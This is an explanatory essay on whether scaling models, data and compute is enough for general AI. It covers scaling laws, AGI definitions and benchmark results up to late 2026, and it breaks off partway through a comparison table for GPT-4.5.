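# Whether more data and larger data centres are enough for general AI, and what military and medical use has shown

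## What the claim says and which evidence bears on it

Scaling an artificial intelligence (AI) model means improving it by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computing power. Scaling produced the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Many AI developers and investors believe that further scaling, in bigger data centres, will be enough to produce general AI, meaning machines that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. They often also promise that more capable AI will give armies an advantage in war and improve patients' health. Evidence that scaling will produce general AI is not necessarily evidence that more capable AI will bring these military and medical benefits.

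### How a large model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. They start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion.

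Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers, so developers can train on a large part of the internet.

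The loss measures a model's error. For one prediction it is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that guesses blindly among 256 possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character, and one that gives the right character a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described what a model has to learn as its loss falls. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces brings the loss to about 5 bits. Learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. People guessing the next character have a loss of about 0.7 bits. The later improvements look tiny. For example, always picking the right pronoun for a name, rather than choosing between "he" and "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Yet Gwern argued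 that the last fractions of a bit demand the most intelligence, because the remaining errors are ones such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but is unreliable at carrying out a request, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that at this stage scores on contest mathematics rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training brings roughly the same gain.

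A developer can also use more computing power after training, while the model works on a task. This additional inference-time compute lets the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or try several solutions, before it answers, without changing its parameters.

Training and running a model both take a great deal of arithmetic. GPT-3's training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or some 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken ten years on a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Developers therefore split the work among many graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do large numbers of multiplications at once. A data centre supplies the chips, the fast links between them, the electricity and the cooling. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 after its largest training run up to then, according to Fried (2026),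 in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A bigger data centre provides more compute for training and inference, but the text to learn from and the method of learning have to come from elsewhere.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The best-known argument for relying on computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Sutton (2019). It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In computer chess, one of Sutton's examples, most researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied instead on massive, deep search through possible moves, using special hardware. The researchers who had favoured human knowledge complained that brute force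 was not a general strategy and not how people play. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first and then stops helping, while computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually do better.

Sutton's lesson concerns which methods to choose, and people still had to work out how to apply the two he recommended, search and learning. The lesson also doesn't show that language models are the right kind of learning. Patel, cautiously paraphrasing Sutton's later doubts, suggested to Amodei that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, and custom-built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, since no human reads trillions of words, but guessed that it probably does not matter.

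The scaling hypothesis goes further than the bitter lesson. In the strong form that Gwern described, once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed that ability into it. Gwern also described how the hypothesis might have failed. The finer points of reasoning might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large models. Or abstraction might have needed a different architecture, in which case existing designs would have levelled off however large they became. Gwern thought GPT-3 had answered these doubts well enough to justify further scaling, but its success could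 not show that further scaling would produce general AI.

### The strong claim, the weak claim and "alone"

The strong claim is that more data and compute, applied to present methods, will be enough to produce general AI capability. The weak claim is that scale is the main driver of progress, but that new methods are needed to make use of it. If either claim is true, larger models should be better than smaller ones, so a record of steady improvement is not evidence for one over the other.

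There is no agreed line between scaling a method and changing it. Amodei's version of the hypothesis, which dates from 2017, has seven ingredients: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can go on scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers in a large network stable. Amodei holds that other things, including clever new techniques, matter little. But developers have since changed the objective. GPT-3 learned purely by predicting text, whereas the models of 2026 also go through extensive reinforcement learning. The view, held by some in 2020, that text prediction alone would suffice has therefore not been properly tested, because developers added reinforcement learning before they had scaled text prediction as far as it could go. Anyone who regards reinforcement learning as one more thing to scale can say that the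 hypothesis is intact. The strong claim is testable only if "present methods" has a fixed meaning, and the natural choice is the combination in use at the end of 2026: pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute.

More efficient algorithms raise the same difficulty. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates three yearly rates of growth: 1.5 times for computing power per dollar, 2.5 times for spending on hardware, and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given result requires. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Cheaper computing power and higher spending account for a factor of only 3.75. Better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and at this rate they would cut the compute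 needed for a given result by a factor of roughly 59,000 over ten years.

Genewein and colleagues note that most of these gains come from many small refinements rather than a few breakthroughs. A defender of the strong claim can reply that each refinement only saves compute that a developer could have bought instead. That is reasonable over one year but much less so over ten, because nobody could have bought 59,000 times the hardware. In any case, effective compute counts improvements in method as if they were extra hardware, so a trend plotted against it cannot show the effect of scale alone.

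### What would count as general AI

Whether the strong claim is true also depends on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, each of which counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what one has learned, and a model that scores zero on this ability can reach a total of at most 90%.

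Google DeepMind's researchers have used more than one standard for general AI. Genewein and colleagues define it as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, asks for human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. As Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*, he has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system with only the knowledge of 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which few well-educated adults could do.

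These differences affect whether people think AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connected the announcement with the charter's definition. The newsletter techtrenches.dev objected that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. It added that even a high score on GDPval would measure performance on one-off tasks rather than in jobs that a person holds for months. Hassabis, who uses the more demanding standard, still put AGI two to three years away in 2026.

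The choice of definition affects the scaling claim most directly when it comes to memory. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, and making the model larger does not by itself let it retain what it learned from last week's work. Hendrycks and colleagues require that ability for general AI, so under their definition the strong claim needs some reason to think that scale will supply it. Amodei suggests that models adapt well within a very long input, so a long enough input might replace much of what memory does. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the lack of memory matters only to the extent that it stops a model from doing a job. The strong claim could therefore be true under OpenAI's definition but false under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

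Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions suit the finances of whoever offers them. They point to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit, which a company could reach through strong sales. This criticism is stronger against loose announcements than against the strong claim stated above, which covers the full range of human cognitive tasks and so can turn out to be false.

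### Why benefit is a separate question

The second claim is that more capable AI gives armed forces an advantage in war and improves people's health. Hanna and Bender report a sweeping version of the medical claim, Hassabis's suggestion that AI could eliminate all diseases within five to ten years. The military claim is that a force whose software finds and ranks targets faster will defeat one without such software.

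Even if the strong claim is true, good results in medicine or war need not follow. A correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and the patient receives it. In war, advantage is relative, and an opponent may have the same model, or may disperse and hide. An army can also destroy many targets without getting closer to its goal. Results in these fields also need not show whether the claim is true. A small program that reads one kind of scan well may save lives while being nowhere near general, so a medical success need not support the strong claim. A failed project may have used a model far weaker than the best of its day, so its failure need not count against the claim.

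Amodei also separates what models can do from their spread through the economy. He describes one fast exponential for capability and another, downstream of it, for adoption, which legal reviews, security permissions and old software hold back. Patel doubted this explanation, arguing that if an AI can read a company's files in minutes, it ought to be easier to take on than a new employee. He suspected that people blame slow adoption when the models are not yet capable enough. The same dispute arises with every disappointing deployment, because the cause may be the model or the conditions in which it is used.

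Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. Amodei recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalized poorly to other kinds of text. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because the software recommends a different one. This can happen with any decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks options for a person who makes the decision. A process measure describes how work is done, such as the number of diagnostic errors in a hospital. It can improve without any change in an outcome measure, which describes the result that matters, such as how many patients survive.

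No single kind of evidence reaches both claims.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | How loss falls as models, data and compute grow | Which abilities a given loss will bring |
| Test results | What models can do on set tasks | Whether scale or method produced the gain; performance in a real job |
| Studies that separate scale from method | How much each contributed to past progress | Whether the same split will hold in future |
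| Supply of data, chips, power and money | How long scaling can continue | Whether it would be enough if it did |
| Expert opinion | What informed people expect, and their reasons | Whether they are right |
| Military record | How particular systems performed in particular operations | What a more capable model would have done |
| Randomised medical trials | Whether a particular tool changed care or health | How a newer or larger model would do |
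| Medical AI in routine use | How a tool fares outside a trial | In most cases, whether the tool caused the change |

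## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the model's size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many small models, fitting a formula to their losses and extending it to models too expensive to train more than once. Scaling laws are the most exact evidence that scale improves models, and developers plan their largest training runs around them. But they predict loss rather than the abilities that all the definitions of general AI concern.

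### Kaplan's laws and Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind almost all large language models. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in size, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two limited performance. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Here, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

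The team also varied the shape of the networks, which made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on the later ones. So the finding that scale matters much more than design holds among transformers, but it doesn't account for the improvement that came from inventing them.

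Kaplan and colleagues also advised that, given ten times the compute, developers should make a model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice, building larger models and leaving the amount of data almost unchanged. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so that ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the model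 size with the lowest loss at each. Both methods supported the conclusion, as did a formula fitted to all the results.

To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter), more than four times as many. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The result confirmed a prediction made in advance, although the evidence comes from a single pair of large models.

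Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the disagreement. First, Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training programs usually reduce it gradually, and a model does best when the reduction ends at the same time as training. A loss measured partway through the schedule is worse than the same model would have reached on a schedule of the right length, which distorts the comparison between more data and more parameters. Second, Kaplan's models were mostly much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

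A third explanation is that the two teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, while Hoffmann's team included them. These parameters are a large share of the total in a small model. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) could reproduce the gap by leaving them out or including them. Whichever explanation matters most, a choice of measurement led several companies to build models much too large for their computing budgets.

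Developers no longer strictly follow Hoffmann's ratio, also called the Chinchilla rule, because it minimises the cost of training a model but ignores the cost of running it, which is lower for a smaller model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3. The version with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, though the ratio would have called for about 200 billion, and its performance was still improving when training ended.

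### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token after pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because several different words could often come next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training, since the model sees a finite sample of text and makes a finite number of adjustments. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The loss uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

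Training compute can be estimated with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes 2N operations, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6N per token. For GPT-3, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which agrees with the figure of about 3 × 10²³ in the previous section.

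The table starts from Chinchilla's model size and amount of training data, then raises the compute. Because compute (C) depends on the product of model size (N) and data (D), splitting a tenfold increase evenly between them multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
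| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Operations (C) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Total loss, including E = 1.69 | 1.937 | 1.865 | 1.814 |
| Share of the reducible loss removed | – | 29% | 50% |

Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%. Most of that loss is irreducible, but the increase removes 29% of the 0.247 nats that a better model could remove. Removing half of the 0.247 nats takes a hundred times the compute, and halving the remainder takes roughly another hundredfold increase. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5% with the first tenfold increase, and it could never exceed 18.5%.

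The formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher's size and data, which is 0.057 higher than Chinchilla's. Dividing the same compute better between model size and data therefore lowers the predicted loss nearly four-fifths as much as the next tenfold increase in compute would. That gain required no extra hardware, and it fits the weak claim, that new methods are needed to make good use of scale, better than the strong one.

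### How far to trust the fit

The formula describes models of up to about 16 billion parameters well, but its constants become less certain beyond that. Hoffmann's methods give similar results for how to divide the compute budgets the team tested, but their estimates differ widely for a model with 10 trillion parameters. The training curves give an estimate of 216 trillion tokens, and the formula gives more than 1,400 trillion.

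The published margins of error don't reflect this. The exponent that links the best model size to compute had 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.454 and 0.455. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Besiroglu and colleagues, who partly rebuilt the data for the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), judged such intervals implausibly narrow. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) adds that several sets of constants can fit the same measurements equally well. When they do, the fitting program determines which set the researchers report.

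Researchers also have to choose the form of the equation. Most of the papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) fit some kind of power law, but researchers may base the exact form on intuition, earlier work or the data they happen to have. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula often fits much worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. They also showed that leaving out the irreducible loss, as Kaplan's main equations do, can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

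Their own results support the power law itself, provided that only one quantity varies at a time. When they varied the amount of data, a power law had 50 to 100 times less squared error than an exponential curve, which would have forecast that loss levels off much sooner. It is therefore reasonable to expect loss to keep falling slowly with scale, at least somewhat beyond the tested range, but it is unwise to rely on the third decimal place in the table.

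### Why power laws appear

A theory of why scaling laws hold would help to predict how far they extend. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still counted at least three distinct explanations. Most proposed explanations attribute the laws to the structure of the data.

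*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats learning as drawing a surface through data points. If the data vary in d independent ways, a network with N parameters can divide the possible inputs into roughly N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the surface with a flat piece in each patch, the error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss to the square of the error. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d), so adding parameters helps less when d is larger. The theory is hard to test on language because the number of dimensions it implies depends on which fitted exponent is used. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, and Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53.

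Another theory, which Barkeshli and colleagues trace to Michaud and others, starts from how often a model needs each skill. Suppose the k-th most common skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+s), for some positive s. A model that has learned the n most common skills fails on the rest, whose shares add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/n^s. The loss therefore follows a power law again, even if the model learns each skill all at once.

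*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the most precise test so far. Earlier tokens help to predict the next one, but their influence fades with distance n, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P, and a model cannot detect a real influence weaker than that. The greatest distance it can use therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). The reducible loss, which is the avoidable uncertainty about the next token, shrinks with that distance as n^(−γ), so it should fall with sample size as P^(−γ/(2β)).

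Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ in a collection of Wikipedia articles and a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predicted exponent, which used no fitted constants, matched the losses of models they trained from scratch. The derivation assumes that the network quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. They tested the derivation only on small datasets and only for growth in data, so it doesn't explain the effect of model size.

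Barkeshli and colleagues found that a scaling law can appear even when the training data contain no power laws. They built a random network of about 8,000 points with 50,000 links, generated sequences by moving from point to point at random, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. Loss fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data. The structure of the data can still affect the exponent. When the researchers trained models on progressively simpler imitations of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily.

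If the data largely determine the exponent, better data might make the curve steeper, while buying more hardware only moves a developer along it. Cagnetta and colleagues mention work by Sorscher and others that beat power-law scaling by selecting the training examples. That would be an improvement in method that the usual plots of loss against compute would not have predicted.

### From loss to ability

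Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that a smooth fall in loss may hide qualitative changes, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called such changes emergent abilities. Shu and colleagues quote a definition of an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores stay close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rise well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models. An ability that current models lack may therefore appear in the next one, but earlier rises are not evidence that it will.

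Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come largely from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, will score p¹⁰. The score rises from 0.1% to only 11% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then reaches 60% when p reaches 0.95. If researchers count the wrong tokens instead, the same model improves smoothly.

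This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one the user cares about. If the argument holds, researchers may be able to forecast that score by measuring p in small models, extending the trend and calculating the score from it. But many tasks have no such measure of partial success. It is hard, for example, to define what counts as a tenth of a mathematical proof.

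Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, replies that the debate over scoring misses the point, because networks are complex systems whose abilities nobody can derive from their parts. One of Havlík's examples is that changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect training as much as replacing all of them with new random values. But networks that differ in their details can still perform almost equally well. Kaplan's team estimated that different random starting values changed the loss by only about 0.02. Havlík may be right about what emergence is, but the argument doesn't let us predict which ability will appear at which scale.

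Later researchers had more success predicting averages. Shu and colleagues report that Gadre and others found a law relating loss to average performance across tasks, for models trained well past the Chinchilla ratio. Results on individual tasks vary more. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Human forecasts were no more accurate. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

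Another gap is that the formula covers only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from more compute at the time of use, although larger pre-training runs still help. The strong claim concerns all three together. Even if the Chinchilla formula is completely correct, it doesn't predict how much reinforcement learning will improve a model with a given loss.

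### Arguments that scale cannot be enough

Some critics think they can rule out the strong claim without waiting for larger models. One argument is that abilities must flatten because the loss curve flattens towards a floor. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, projected Hoffmann's law onto scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that they level off near 95%. This result proves little, because Shukla used a type of curve that always levels off, on a test that nobody can score above 100%. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters. When compute is split optimally between parameters and data, the formula's exponent for compute is only about 0.15.

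The irreducible loss reflects uncertainty in the text, so a better version of the argument, which relies on that loss alone, is wrong to treat it as a limit on the model. Someone who knows everything about a fair die still has a loss of 2.6 bits per throw. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point by imagining random tokens added to the training text. The loss would rise by a constant amount, and the meaningful measure would be the distance from the new floor. Even a small reduction in that distance might bring a large gain in quality.

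Kaplan and his colleagues also guessed where progress would stop. Their laws for compute and data contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and they suggested that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text. They said these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The Llama 3 models were still improving at 15 trillion tokens, which suggests that the guess was too low. The contradiction arose because Kaplan recommended adding data so slowly, and it largely disappears if data grow as fast as Hoffmann recommended. Returns still diminish, however, and a developer may run out of money or text long before its models have learned all they can from text.

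Rare cases are a more serious difficulty. If skills follow the pattern that Michaud and others proposed, there are always rarer skills that a model hasn't learned, and they barely affect its average loss. In a situation that affects one token in a million, a model that gives the right token a probability of 0.1% instead of 50% adds only about 0.000006 nats to its average loss. The tenfold increase in compute in the table lowers the loss by more than 10,000 times that amount. A model could therefore follow the scaling law exactly and still fail badly in a rare emergency.

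The usual reply is that a large model learns general rules that cover cases it has never seen, just as someone who can add does not need to have seen every sum. Kaplan and colleagues found some support for this when they tested their models on books and Wikipedia, which differed from the training text. Loss was somewhat higher on these texts, but it fell in parallel with the loss on familiar text. Still, these are common kinds of writing, and an average over them can hide the same rare failures. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as "jagged" because they could answer expert science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Developers can add examples of a known weakness to the training data, but they have to find the weakness first. A low average loss is therefore poor evidence of reliability, though this does not show that scale must fail, since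 people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

The last argument is that text lacks the information needed to learn causes. It relies on a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, between seeing that two things go together and knowing what happens when someone intervenes. For example, doctors might give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. Hospital records would then show a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, even if it helped them. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a higher risk of death for patients on the drug, but the prediction would be a bad guide to prescribing it. More records of the same kind would make the prediction more precise but still wouldn't show whether the drug helps.

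Besides such records, however, text includes reports of randomised trials, repair manuals and explanations of why things happen, and a model needs to learn from these to predict them well. Reinforcement learning also lets a model intervene for itself, for example by changing a program, running it and seeing the result. An earlier argument of this kind also gives reason for caution. Cagnetta and colleagues recall Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which challenged the idea that anyone could learn a language from example sentences alone. Language models have since acquired rich linguistic competence from text, though from far more of it than any child hears.

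A model cannot learn the effect of an untried drug from existing text, however much of it there is. People don't know the effect either until they run a trial, so this gap alone does not keep a model below human level. Whether the model can then retain the result is a separate question about memory.

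## What larger models have achieved, and how much of it scale explains

Scaling laws predict loss rather than ability, so tests are needed to show what successive models can do. A single test rarely stays useful for long, because within a year or two the best models answer almost every question correctly. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

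The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability θ, and each test has a difficulty b and a steepness a. The model's expected score is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score one half. Because different models were given overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no test in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

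### The record up to late 2026

The record begins with GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023. Over the next two years, the best score among models that answer directly rose by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's trend line, fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026, gives about 168 for that week, with 174 at the top of its 90% prediction interval.

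Scores on individual tests have risen even more steeply. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many disciplines. ARC-AGI-2 contains puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part.

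| Test | Best score when new | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| FrontierMath | under 2% (November 2024) | 98% on Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra |

The early scores come from the papers that introduced the tests. Anthropic published the latest figure for Humanity's Last Exam, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, confirmed the one for ARC-AGI-2. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the ARC-AGI-3 score, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the FrontierMath score. The test conditions differ somewhat. For example, the 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam was achieved with tools. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured 53%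 for Claude Fable 5, although refusals affected 9% of the tasks.

Tests with known answers always leave some doubt about whether a model has seen similar questions in training. The mathematical results of 2026 don't have this problem, because nobody knew the answers. An OpenAI system solved the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics and had been a Millennium Prize Problem since 2000. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages and has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the proof (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). A research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008 (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*).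 Genewein and colleagues also list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time.

Models have overcome most of the specific failures that sceptics cited in 2024 and 2025. ARC puzzles were the standard example of reasoning that language models could not do, and written proofs were another. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the problems from that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the models they first tested all averaged below 5%. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Shukla wrote in 2025 that frontier models had reached about 90% of the maximum achievable performance on general benchmarks and that the next generation would be only marginally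 better. The table above contradicts that forecast. Shukla's prediction that the next breakthroughs would come from post-training and from letting models think for longer was much better.

### One model, two scores

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the test setup. In November 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the gain of nearly 30 points required no additional training or larger model.

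OpenAI had already used an adapter for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% in September. According to the software company MindStudio, the adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one step of a game to the next. MindStudio considers this fair in itself, since products such as ChatGPT normally do the same. But it objects that OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models run without the adapter.

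The adapted setup is closer to normal use, so its score is the better guide to what a product can do. The standard setup is arguably the better test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game as a person does, because remembering what one has tried is part of that task and the adapter did some of the remembering. The choice of setup also affects the ranking. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the adapter is neither more data nor more compute, the rise from under 1% in March to 100% in November overstates what scale achieved in those eight months. Even so, 70.3% on the standard setup is a very large improvement.

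### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 was the nearest thing to a public test of scaling pre-training by itself. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model up to then, and it did not use the new reasoning methods. OpenAI never published the model's training compute. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding members, said that each half-step in the version number had meant roughly ten times as much pre-training compute, which would put GPT-4.5 at about ten times GPT-4.

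The Chinchilla formula predicts that a tenfold increase will remove a little under a third of the reducible loss. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the team said the scaling laws had held for the new model, so this prediction appears to have come true. The formula does not predict what users will notice, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that this "giant, expensive model" would not "crush benchmarks".

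OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), compared the new model with GPT-4o, an earlier model that also answered directly, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks before.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
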